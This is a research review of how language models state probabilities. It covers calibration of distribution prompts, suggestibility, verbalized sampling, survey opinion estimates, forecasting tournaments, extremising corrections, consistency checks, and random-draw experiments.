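Wang and colleagues don't report the entropy of the distributions, but their accuracy and calibration figures limit how flat the distributions could have been. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE. GPT-4.1 got 71.4% of the questions right with an ECE of 0.136, so its top answer had an average probability of at least 58%. The same calculation gives minimums of 51% for DeepSeek-V3, 46% for Qwen3-30B and 34% for Qwen3-4B. An even split would give each answer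 25% on a four-option question and 10% on a ten-option one. The three larger models therefore didn't usually report even splits, but the limit is weaker for Qwen3-4B. ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the top answers' probabilities were too high or too low.

The researchers also asked for all possible answers without requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. In another version, they again left out this requirement but had a program divide each number by the total.

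| Version | Qwen3-4B, ECE | Qwen3-4B, AUROC | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.391 | 0.629 | 0.223 | 0.680 |
| A program divides by the total | 0.145 | 0.645 | 0.109 | 0.750 |
| The model makes the numbers add up | 0.202 | 0.670 | 0.136 | 0.760 |

Most of the gain in calibration can come from rescaling a model's numbers, without the model taking any extra care. If a model writes 90, 60 and 30 for three options, a program can divide each by their total of 180 to get 50%, 33% and 17%, which removes the overconfident 90. This division gave the lowest ECE in both models. Wang and colleagues argue that the rule makes a model assign its confidence more carefully. The models' own adjustments did slightly better on AUROC, which is some support for this argument, but on open questions AUROC was slightly higher without the rule than with it (0.733 against 0.718 in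 GPT-4.1).

For open questions, the prompt included a "None of the above" option to hold the probability of every answer the model had not listed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the models tended to list more candidates and assign more probability to "None of the above" when they were less confident, though the trend had sharp breaks.

Asking for a distribution can also make results worse. On olympiad mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73.4% with the single-probability prompt to 67.0% with the distribution prompt, and its AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.653. The researchers' explanation is that a chain of mathematical steps leads to one answer, so the model has no natural list of alternatives to compare it with.

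Models don't always give probabilities that sum to 1, even when told to. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, gave nine open models this instruction, and only 40% of 180 replies had a total between 0.95 and 1.05. The median total for each model ranged from 0.81 for Llama-3.3-70B to 1.29 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers rescaled every reply before analysing it.

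### Candidates rated one at a time

The totals can be even further from 100% when the model rates each candidate in a separate conversation. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that can't reliably give the birth year of the actor Kang Ji-hwan. It might assign 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to 1990. The paper calls this suggestibility, meaning that a model with little knowledge of a topic gives a claim more confidence because the claim appears in the prompt.

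The researchers tested the idea on 1,000 TriviaQA questions with Qwen3-8B. The model generated several candidate answers to each question and judged each one separately. The researchers then added up its confidence in all the candidates, adjusting for overlap between them. They measured confidence by the probability of the token "Yes" relative to "No", rather than by a number the model wrote. A well-calibrated model's total should be about 1 when one of the candidates is right and about 0 when none is. If the model were simply confident in its mistakes, the totals should be similar for right and wrong answers.

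Qwen3-8B's totals had a higher mean and median on questions it got wrong than on questions it got right. Many of the wrongly answered questions had totals near 0, but others had very high totals. The model was therefore more likely to accept several incompatible answers on questions it got wrong, as suggestibility predicts.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct for this by dividing the confidence in the main answer by the total, unless the total is below 1. They then average the result with the answer's frequency in repeated samples. This lowered ECE by an average of 0.099 on TriviaQA compared with the next best method. On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, the average improvement was 0.092 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

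Dividing the ratings by their sum can create a flat distribution that the model never stated. Two ratings of 60% become 50% each, and so do two ratings of 95%. In the second case, the model rated two incompatible claims as very likely, which is very different from giving each a 50% chance. A researcher who publishes only the rescaled numbers hides this difference.

### Lists, probabilities and caps

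A chatbot that gets the same request for a joke about coffee five times may well tell the same joke five times. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of it to typicality bias, the tendency of the people who rate models' replies to prefer familiar text. They write the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

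$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the pretrained model and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is positive, a more typical response gets a higher reward than an equally good but unusual one.

Post-training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the pretrained model. The solution to this problem is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Substituting the reward above gives

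$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

The last factor cancels among equally good responses, so training raises their pretrained probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. For example, if $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the exponent is 3. Four equally good jokes with pretrained probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% then have probabilities of 64%, 27%, 8% and 1% after training, and flatness falls from 0.92 to 0.64.

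To test whether $\alpha$ is positive, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had rated equally correct. Raters found the more typical response more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the pretrained model used to measure typicality. This is good evidence of the bias in that dataset, but it doesn't give the size of the exponent, which also depends on the $\beta$ a developer chooses.

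Typicality bias makes a model's output sharper, so it can't explain flat reports by itself. The theory was built for free-form responses, but if it also applies to written numbers, the bias should favour whatever figure people usually write in that position, which might contribute to the clustering on 95.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests. "Tell me a joke" yields the most typical joke. "Tell me five jokes" yields a typical list, which they describe as a uniform distribution of related items, much as each joke appears once in a list without repeats. "Tell me five jokes with their probabilities" should yield something closer to the varied distribution that the model learned in pretraining. They call this third kind of prompt verbalized sampling. Their claim about uniformity concerns the items in a plain list, so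 it is not evidence that models state uniform probabilities.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly. This result concerns the responses, and the probabilities stated with them could still be poor estimates. In the paper's opening example, five coffee jokes have stated probabilities of 18%, 12%, 15%, 10% and 7%. These sum to 62%, leaving the rest for other jokes. Rescaled to sum to 100%, they have a flatness of 0.97. This is one example chosen for display rather than a measurement, and there is no known correct distribution of coffee jokes. But it shows that a stated distribution can be nearly flat even when the method is meant to do better than a uniform list.

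An appendix to the paper does compare the stated probabilities with a reference. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), Zhang and colleagues correlated each answer's stated probability with its frequency in a text corpus, for closed categories such as US states, countries and programming languages. Jhang points out that this reference measures how often an answer occurs in text, not the probability that something is true.

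Correlation is also a poor test of flatness. Suppose four answers have corpus frequencies of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a model states 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%. The correlation is 1, but the model's distribution has a flatness of 0.997, compared with 0.92 for the corpus. A high correlation would show that the model orders the answers correctly and spaces them in proportion, but not that its distribution is as sharp as the corpus distribution.

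The prompt can also ask only for responses with a probability below some threshold. A lower threshold directs the model to less typical responses, and Zhang and colleagues present this as a way for users to tune diversity. Their graph covers thresholds from 0.9 to 0.001 on a diversity axis that runs from about 24 to 27, so the threshold seems to make a fairly small difference compared with the gain from asking for probabilities at all.

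A cap of 10% is easy to satisfy on an open task like joke writing, because unlisted jokes can have the remaining probability, but a cap on a closed list restricts the shape of the whole distribution. With four options and a cap of 40%, the sharpest distribution a model can state is 40, 40, 20, 0, which has a flatness of 0.76. With a cap of 30%, it is 30, 30, 30, 10, which has a flatness of 0.95, and a cap of 25% permits only an even split. A flat report under a tight cap may therefore show only that the model followed the instruction.

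### Travel plans, restaurants and products

Huang and colleagues gave models a much longer list, of 300 US airports. They described a traveller by age, education and departure airport, and asked for the traveller's plans for the next year, with probabilities. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B, at a temperature of 0.2.

For a traveller from Indianapolis, the model named 35 destination airports across 20 replies, and the combined distribution had an entropy of 3.97 bits. An even split over 300 airports has an entropy of 8.23 bits, so the flatness, which is the ratio of the two, is 0.48. Measured against an even split over only the 35 named airports, it is 0.77. The five most likely destinations had 58% of the probability, compared with 14% under an even split over those 35.

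The lower of the two flatness values partly reflects the response format. Replies were limited to 4,096 tokens, which allows fewer than 14 tokens for each of 300 airports, and each entry had to repeat three field names. The model could therefore hardly have listed every airport with an equal probability. The unequal probabilities among the airports it did name are better evidence against a uniform default.

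In a pilot study, the researchers also asked the same model 300 times to name one destination. At a temperature of 0.2, it chose Chicago O'Hare every time, so the entropy was zero. At a temperature of 1, it chose O'Hare in 97% of runs and Chicago Midway in the rest, for an entropy of 0.18 bits. The distribution it stated at that temperature had an entropy of 4.25 bits. The stated distributions were flatter than the sampled frequencies by about 4 bits of entropy.

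This large gap isn't necessarily a sign of hedging, because a model that always gives the most likely answer can still have a broad estimate, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example. Huang and colleagues had no data on where real travellers go, so we can't tell from their study whether 3.97 bits is too flat, too sharp or about right.

The spread varied with the kind of choice. The ten most likely items received 75% of the probability for destinations, 79% for household products and 49% for restaurants. An even split over 300 items would give them 3.3%. Huang and colleagues suggest that many of the restaurants were interchangeable national chains, while a few of the products were obvious best-sellers. If so, the flatter distribution for restaurants may reflect real similarity between the options.

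Spread also varied between models, but not consistently with size. Llama-3.1-8B gave its top destination about 9%, while the 70-billion and 405-billion versions both gave theirs about 17%. The smallest Mistral model also had the most diffuse distributions in its family, but among the Qwen models the largest did. Llama-3.1-8B's distributions also changed much more from one reply to the next, so its average looks flatter than its individual replies.

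### Survey answers

Opinion surveys provide human answers to compare with the models' estimates, which the travel study lacks. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used 92 questions from three surveys on science and health, American public opinion, and moral values. They asked models to state what share of people would choose each answer. For comparison, they also had the models answer the questions themselves five times, with either the same prompt or five paraphrases, and counted the answers.

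Their score is 1 minus the earth mover's distance, taken as a share of its maximum. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. Across five main models and all three surveys, stated distributions scored 80.1% on average when the prompt didn't describe any particular group of people. Counting answers scored 64.0% with repeated prompts and 64.1% with paraphrases. Only one of the five models, the small open model OLMo-2-7B, scored lower with stated distributions than with repeated prompts, and the difference was slight.

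Jhang reports a similar result from Meister and colleagues (2025), who found that the opinion distributions models wrote out were closer to the population's than distributions read from token probabilities.

Part of this advantage may come from flatness alone. Kambhatla and colleagues illustrate their method with a human distribution of 25%, 50%, 10% and 15% over four answers about trust in doctors and nurses, ranging from "a lot" to "not at all". An even split would score 88% against this distribution, compared with 78% for a model that chose the most common answer in every run and 62% for one that always chose "a lot". A score of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an even split would score.

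Indirect evidence about that figure comes from a regression that Kambhatla and colleagues trained to correct the models' distributions. The regression predicted the human share for each option from that option's stated probability alone, without its wording or position. If the stated probabilities were useless, the best prediction would be the same share for every option, which after rescaling is an even split. On the survey of moral values, with no group described, nine of the 15 corrected scores are exactly 80.3%, although they come from four models and three ways of obtaining a distribution. This is most likely because the regression produced the same even split in each case.

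If that is right, an even split would have scored 80.3% on those questions. Before correction, OLMo-2-7B's stated distributions scored 86.6%, but those of the other four models scored between 64.6% and 75.2%, further from people's answers than an even split. These four models therefore can't have been stating even splits. They favoured some answers too strongly or favoured the wrong ones, and the score doesn't distinguish between those two errors.

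### Ranges for an unknown quantity

When the unknown is a quantity, such as an average salary, the equivalent of a flat report is a very wide distribution. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and Andreas asked models for probability distributions for 178 statistics from Glassdoor (salaries), Pitchbook (company finance) and NHANES (a US health survey). Most of the statistics combined randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them. The models answered by choosing a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and giving its parameters.

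The distributions were too narrow for company finance and health, and too wide for salaries. If a normal distribution is correct, 80% of the true values should lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. On the finance questions, the range had to extend to between two and three standard deviations to cover 80%, even for the best models, so their distributions should have been about twice as wide.

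The prompt may have contributed to this. One version gave 0.2 to 1.0 as the typical range for the spread parameter of a lognormal distribution, and models tended to choose the lognormal for skewed quantities such as company valuations. Still, Renda and colleagues found that the results changed little when they varied the way they asked for the distribution, the temperature, or the general instructions.

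The stated distributions carried information. The researchers compared them with estimates from five records drawn at random from the relevant group, such as five patients or five job postings. The central estimate of OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than the five-record estimate for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the salary statistics. Combining the model's distribution with the five records beat using the records alone in about 70% of cases in every subject.

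Stated width was a less reliable guide to error. Wider distributions went with larger errors in the health data, as they should, but not consistently in the other two datasets. So even when a model avoids very narrow and very wide distributions, the widths it states may not show which of its estimates deserve more trust.

### Several estimates of one probability

A yes-or-no question has two options, so a single probability fixes the whole distribution. Jhang, Kamath and colleagues (2026) collected such probabilities for 210 everyday inferences. Eight reasoning models rarely gave middle values and leaned toward the two ends, the opposite of a fifty-fifty default, while people's ratings were spread along the scale.

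Jhang tested whether asking for several estimates would change this. The questions came from a dataset in which a short description suggests a conclusion and a further sentence makes it more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang compared asking the model for a single probability of the conclusion with asking for five possible probabilities, each with a weight, and taking their weighted average.

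The five-estimate version reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 combinations of model and setup, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. Some reduction is inevitable, because the weighted average can reach 100% only if every estimate with any weight is 100%. For example, if a model gives 100%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the estimate with the most weight is 100%, but the average is 93%.

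The averages also responded less to new information in most setups. In the setup with the largest gap, the extra sentence moved the average 13.7 points less than it moved the single estimate. In 14 of the 15 setups, the estimate with the highest weight moved more than the weighted average, which in turn moved more than an unweighted average, so the weights preserved some of the response. The dataset records only whether a sentence should raise or lower the probability, not by how much, so the less extreme answers might be better calibrated or just less sensitive to evidence.

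### Changing the options or removing information

A few of these experiments come close to testing whether stated probabilities move to a new even split when the number of options changes, as the principle of indifference predicts. Huang and colleagues list a change in the number of options among their checks but give no figures for it. Wang and colleagues removed "None of the above" from the options for open questions, and ECE rose from 0.331 to 0.501 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.100 to 0.126 in GPT-4.1. Calibration got worse, but these figures don't show whether the models spread the freed probability evenly over the remaining options or added it to the one they already rated most likely.

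Huang and colleagues also removed information, by leaving out the traveller's age and education. Averaged over 298 departure airports, the distributions stated with and without these details had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.13, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Switching between any two sizes of Llama model changed the distribution more. The divergence doesn't show whether the distributions became flatter or sharper. The model also still had the departure airport and the names of all the destinations, which is enough to base a preference on.

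The evidence against a uniform default thus comes from exam questions, opinion surveys, and questions about familiar products and places, where models have relevant information. There is much less evidence from questions where they have none. An experimenter could invent four football clubs, ask for each one's chance of winning a tournament, and then add facts about them one at a time. An even split would be correct at the start. A model with a uniform default would stay near that split even after the facts favoured one club, while a model that tends to avoid even splits would pick a favourite before any facts supported it.

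## Forecasts of real events and questions that cannot be scored

Questions about the future are a good test of hedging because nobody knows the answer when the model gives its probability, and that probability can be scored once the outcome is known. Exam questions may appear in a model's training data along with their answers, so a high probability can come from memory. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, gave this risk of memorization as their reason for entering GPT-4 in a forecasting tournament.

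A model hedges a forecast when it states a probability closer to 50% than the evidence supports. A single forecast can't reveal hedging, because 60% may have been the right probability for an event that then happened. Researchers group many forecasts by stated probability and plot how often the events in each group happened. A calibrated forecaster's curve follows the diagonal. If a model hedges, events it gives 70% might happen 85% of the time and events it gives 30% might happen only 15% of the time, so its curve is steeper than the diagonal and crosses it at 50%.

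### GPT-4 against a constant 50%

The tournament ran from July to October 2023 on the forecasting site Metaculus and had 843 participants. Schoenegger and Park used its 23 yes-or-no questions, on subjects such as a car workers' strike and India's Moon landing. They told GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster, a person with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts. GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20, while the participants' median forecast scored 0.07. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and with so few questions GPT-4's improvement on that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

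Schoenegger and Park suspected that training on human feedback might pull GPT-4's forecasts toward 50%, but their test didn't support this. They found that GPT-4's forecasts were typically 21 percentage points away from 50% and the crowd's were 29 points away, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

The same figures allow a more direct check. Suppose someone multiplies the distance of every forecast from 50% by $k$. The average Brier score becomes

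$$0.25-2km+k^2v$$

where $v$ is the mean squared distance from 50% and $m$ is the average of $(p-\tfrac12)(o-\tfrac12)$, with $p$ the forecast and $o$ the outcome coded 0 or 1. The best multiplier is $m/v$. For GPT-4, $v$ is about 0.044, and its score of 0.20 implies an $m$ of about 0.047, so the best multiplier is close to 1. Its forecasts were already about as far from 50% as its knowledge justified. For the crowd, the best multiplier is about 1.6, so on these questions people were more cautious than they needed to be. GPT-4 did badly mainly because it was on the wrong side of 50% for seven questions, compared with one for the crowd. Twenty-three questions are too few to settle how GPT-4 forecasts in general.

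### A shortage of low probabilities

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system around GPT-4 that searched for news, wrote arguments on both sides and combined six forecasts into one. On 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, it scored 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. Without news, the best of 14 models scored 0.208, and most were near 0.25 or worse.

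On a separate set of 840 questions, the system rarely gave low probabilities, even when the crowd was nearly certain that something wouldn't happen. Its calibration curve was slightly too steep at the ends, the pattern that hedging produces. Halawi and colleagues suggested that safety training had taught the model to hedge, and illustrated this with one reply. Their explanation remains a hypothesis because all 14 of their models had gone through post-training, so they had no pretrained model for comparison.

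Combining forecasts can also produce too few low figures. If four forecasts are 2% and two are 20%, their average is 8%, much higher than most of them. The system's hedging was mild, and standard methods for correcting calibration didn't improve its scores.

### Extremising

The claim that models hedge appears in its plainest form in a report from Bridgewater AIA Labs, the AI research group of an investment firm. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, write that a model will often give 60% where 85% would be right, and they blame post-training with human feedback. Their remedy is extremising, which pushes each forecast away from 50%:

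$$\hat p=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

With $a=1$ nothing changes, and larger values push harder. Alur and colleagues used $a=\sqrt3$, or about 1.73, a value they took from earlier work so as not to fit it to their own questions. A forecast of 0.65 then becomes

$$\frac{0.65^{1.73}}{0.65^{1.73}+0.35^{1.73}}\approx 0.75$$

The change improves the expected Brier score only if the new figure is closer than the old one to how often such events happen. The last column of the table gives the frequency at which extremising starts to improve the score.

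| Stated probability | After extremising | Helps if such events happen more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | never |
| 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 65% | 75% | 70% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% |

Extremising moves forecasts away from 50% without changing their order or adding facts about the events. If it improves scores on new questions, the hedged forecasts must already have contained information about the outcomes, and the only problem was that they were too close to 50%.

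Alur and colleagues tested extremising on 498 questions from *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that draws yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and from databases, such as those of economic statistics. Their system, built on OpenAI's o3 model, ran ten separate searches and forecasts per question. The average of the ten scored 0.1140, and extremising improved this to 0.1076. When they instead fitted the correction to the older questions of Halawi and colleagues, the score was 0.1104, still better than with no correction.

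The size of the gain from extremising is a little uncertain. The complete system also scores 0.1076 and includes a supervising model that resolves disagreements among the ten forecasts. That step alone had lowered the score to 0.1125, so extremising may account for only 0.0049 of the improvement.

A more serious difficulty is that extremising also improved the median forecasts of human superforecasters, who don't go through post-training. The best value of $a$ for them was 1.72, almost the same as the value the researchers used for the model. Averages and medians tend to be too cautious because each forecaster, or each run of a model, has only part of the evidence. The gain therefore shows that the combined forecasts were too close to 50%, but not that human feedback caused this.

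The experiment was also a backtest, because the questions had already resolved. The researchers told the search engine to return only older pages, but some pages had changed since their publication date and revealed the outcome. Such leaks move forecasts to the correct side of 50%, which makes extremising look better. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked information, and removing every suspect forecast changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

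In another backtest, on 177 Metaculus questions, Platt scaling moved a model from slightly behind the human crowd to slightly ahead of it. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the model's score fell from 0.0999 to 0.0934 (lower is better), while the crowd scored 0.0952. Platt scaling is a family of corrections that includes extremising, but it can also pull forecasts toward the middle, so this gain alone isn't evidence that the model was hedging. The review also treats backtests as weak evidence that a model matches the best human forecasters.

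### When a moderate forecast is right

Many forecasting questions are hard for everyone, and an honest forecast on them is near 50%. In the test by Halawi and colleagues, the crowd's estimate was between 30% and 70% for about half of the forecasts. On those questions the crowd scored 0.240 and the system 0.238, barely better than a constant 50%. Moving these forecasts closer to 0% or 100% without better evidence would mostly have produced confident mistakes.

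One of Alur and colleagues' examples of hedging has the same problem. They asked o3 whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. The model noted that the index rises in about 61% of months, weighed some other factors and answered 60%. The index rose, but 60% may still have been the right forecast, since the model found little reason to depart from the historical rate.

Their other example is more convincing, but the effect is tiny. The question was whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month. The model estimated that the record had a more than 99% chance of surviving any given week, yet it lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. The record survived, so the reduction worsened the Brier score by 0.0005.

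### Newer models

A later study, partly by the same laboratory, found no benefit from extremising. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The same $\sqrt3$ correction slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. This was despite a warning in the prompt that scoring would penalise overconfidence, which might have been expected to encourage hedging.

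This result rules out hedging strong enough to need such a large correction, but milder hedging could remain. For example, if events that the model gives a 65% chance happen 68% of the time, the model is slightly too cautious, but moving its forecast to 75% overshoots. We also can't conclude from the two studies that GPT-5.1 hedges less than o3, because the questions were different, and Yuan and colleagues corrected single forecasts while the earlier team corrected a combination of ten.

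Forecasts of football matches, which have three possible outcomes, gave similar results. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the probabilities that seven model versions gave for a home win, a draw and an away win. The calibration curves for these averages broadly followed the diagonal, with deviations in some ranges but no consistent bias. Averaging makes forecasts more cautious, so the individual models may have been somewhat overconfident.

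Those models also stated an overall confidence in each forecast, and their more confident forecasts were more accurate on average. From the least to the most confident group, the share of matches in which the outcome rated most likely occurred rose from 49.8% to 73.1%, and the Brier score fell from 0.620 to 0.423. Even the least confident group did better than an even split across the three outcomes, which scores 0.667 when the squared errors are summed.

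Results on prediction-market questions have been weaker in at least one test. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227 on 300 questions from the market Kalshi, and puts superforecasters at 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions. A score near 0.25 can come from timid forecasts or from a mixture of confident hits and confident misses, as GPT-4's tournament showed, so without the calibration curve it is weak evidence of hedging.

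Complete forecasting systems have done much better. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems performed at a level statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024 and becomes less reliable over time. Entrants can combine models, fine-tune them and process their outputs afterwards, so a system's good score doesn't show what probabilities the underlying models stated.

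Some of the information in a model's forecast may come from other people's forecasts. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 0.122 on ForecastBench's market questions, which improved to 0.085 when the prompt included the current market estimate. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the benchmark's forecasters did worse than the market price they were given, and that no forecaster reliably beat it after correcting for the number tested. A system that repeats the market price can have an excellent calibration curve without making any estimate of its own.

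### A lean toward "no"

Forecasts can also err consistently in one direction. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, found that models tended to guess that most events would not happen. This often scores well because most events in many forecasting question sets don't happen, but it requires no judgement about the particular event.

*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes newer cases in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 gave probabilities that conflicted with its own analysis. One question was whether turnout in New York's 2025 mayoral election would exceed 1.3 million. The agent found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary, multiplied this by the historical ratio of 1.22, and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and answered 25%, but more than 2 million people voted in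 the election.

An estimate only just above the threshold would justify a probability near 50%, or slightly more. Going down to 25% leans toward "no", and extremising would have made the forecast worse by lowering it to 13%. In two of Schwarz's other cases, the agent gave probabilities of 8% and 10% to diplomatic events that happened. The examples came from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, and Schwarz calls them rare, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

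A correction for this error needs a second parameter. Alur and colleagues give the more general formula

$$\hat p=\frac{d\,p^a}{d\,p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

in which $a$ spreads the forecasts out and $d$ moves them all toward "yes" or "no". With $a=1$ and $d=2$, a forecast of 25% becomes 40%. A researcher who fits both parameters can find out whether a model hedges, leans to one side or does both.

A system without current information can make wrong forecasts instead of defaulting to 50%. When Alur and colleagues ran their system without search on 64 markets that were still open, its eventual Brier score was 0.3609, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. With search it scored 0.1002. Extremising probably enlarged the errors of the version without search, but it can't move a forecast of 50%, so the system must have been giving other numbers.

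### Checking forecasts without an outcome

Forecasts can be checked for consistency with each other before the outcome is known, or if it never is. Yuan and colleagues had another model write questions related to each original question, and asked GPT-5.1 to forecast each one separately. Some of the new questions negated the original. Others joined it to make a list of at least three outcomes, exactly one of which would happen, or a chain of events in which each implied the next.

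The forecast probabilities often failed to add up to 100%. They were typically off by about 22 points for an event and its negation, and by about 47 points for the longer lists. Averaging ten forecasts per question cut the typical error for negations to 11 points, which means much of that error was random variation between runs. The error for the longer lists fell only to 42 points, which suggests a more systematic cause.

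Those totals were too high on average. Lowering every forecast by the same small proportion cut the squared error for the lists by a fifth, which could not have happened if the totals had averaged 100% or less. A pull toward 50% would produce high totals, since it raises the probabilities of unlikely outcomes. But the suggestibility that Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe also explains them, because each outcome is asked about separately. The poor result for extremising is some evidence against a strong pull toward 50%.

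Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 each group of forecasts and asked it to make them consistent, it removed every inconsistency, but the Brier score became 4% worse. Accuracy also varied with the wording of the question. Before this revision, the forecasts had a worse Brier score on the negated questions (0.176) than on the original questions (0.152), although each pair concerned the same event.

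### A model's probability that it is conscious

Suppose a user asks a model how likely it is to be conscious, and it writes 20%. Nobody has an agreed measurement for scoring this answer, now or at a known date. So nobody can test whether the model is calibrated or hedging on this question, because nobody can say how far from 50% the number should be. A good record on elections or football is only weak evidence of calibration here, since self-knowledge learned on one kind of question can fail on another, as Kadavath and colleagues found when they moved from trivia to story passages.

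For open markets, Alur and colleagues used the market price in place of the unknown outcome. A researcher could likewise compare the model's 20% with a survey of philosophers and neuroscientists. But this would measure agreement with the experts, who may be wrong, and a model could match them by repeating what they have published.

Even when a question cannot be scored, researchers can test whether the model's answer stays stable across runs, wordings, scales and different preceding conversations. If the answers range from 5% to 60%, a reply of 20% is a result for one prompt and shouldn't be treated as the model's estimate. Any report of such a figure should give the exact prompt, the number of runs and the spread of the replies.

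Coherence gives a further test. Let $C$ be the claim that the model is conscious and $F$ the claim that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. The model's answers should satisfy

$$P(C)=P(F)\,P(C\mid F)+P(\text{not }F)\,P(C\mid \text{not }F)$$

If a model gives $F$ a probability of 40%, and puts its chance of being conscious at 40% if $F$ is true and 5% if $F$ is false, its overall probability of being conscious should be 0.16 + 0.03, or 19%. A direct answer of 20% agrees well with that figure, while 50% would conflict with it.

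The same approach can show that a model answers 50% out of habit. Such a model might give 50% to each of three claims: that it is conscious, that it is conscious and able to suffer, and that it is conscious but unable to suffer. The probabilities of the last two should add up to that of the first.

Passing these tests would not show where the number came from. Another model could give $F$ a probability of 90% and reach a coherent answer of 80%, and no outcome would show which of the two was closer to the truth. Stable answers may also come from post-training, if a developer has trained the model to describe itself in a particular way. The 20% could then be the same in every conversation but reflect the developer's choice of wording more than any uncertainty inside the model.

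## Comparing what models state with what they do

When no outcome is available to score a stated probability, researchers can compare it with the model's other outputs. They can read the token probabilities, ask the same question many times, or give the model a choice that should depend on how likely an event is. A mismatch is easiest to interpret when the correct distribution is known, as with marbles in a bag or coin tosses, because the researcher can then tell which output is wrong.

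### Marbles and weighted draws

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave models unfinished sentences about random draws. In one, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the text stops just before the colour of the marble he draws. The chance of red is 99/197, barely over 50%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave "red" a token probability of 99.7%.

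One study tested twelve models on 165,000 prompts about marbles, varying their numbers and colours. The chat versions were told to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text. GPT-4o's average error was about 28 percentage points, converted from the paper's distance measure. Always giving the more common colour 70% would have produced an average error of about 11 points, and choosing a random probability between 27% and 73% would have produced one of about 19 points. None of the twelve models did better than either of these rules.

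The errors depended on irrelevant details. The OpenAI models mostly favoured the more common colour, while several others often favoured whichever colour came first in the sentence, or whichever came second. When the prompt named purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple for all 100 combinations of numbers. When white came first, it tended to favour the more common colour.

Favouring the more common colour is sometimes correct, because it is the best way to guess, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example. A prompt that requests only a random draw is a clearer test.

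Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told models to reply "1" with probability $p$ and "0" otherwise, and ran 100 separate calls for each value of $p$. When $p$ was 45%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied "1" in only two of the 100 calls. Its share of ones was near zero when $p$ was below 50% and near 100% when $p$ was above 50%. Raising the temperature to 2, the maximum, made essentially no difference, and seven other models showed the same kind of step-like pattern.

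The models' answers did depend on the stated probabilities, though. When Yang and Zhang offered two words at 50% each, Gemini chose "sun" more often than "moon" and "human" more often than "alien". When they lowered the first word's probability to 49%, Gemini never chose it, even if it was a word Gemini had chosen more often at 50%. Gemini was therefore using the probabilities to identify the likelier word and then giving that word every time.

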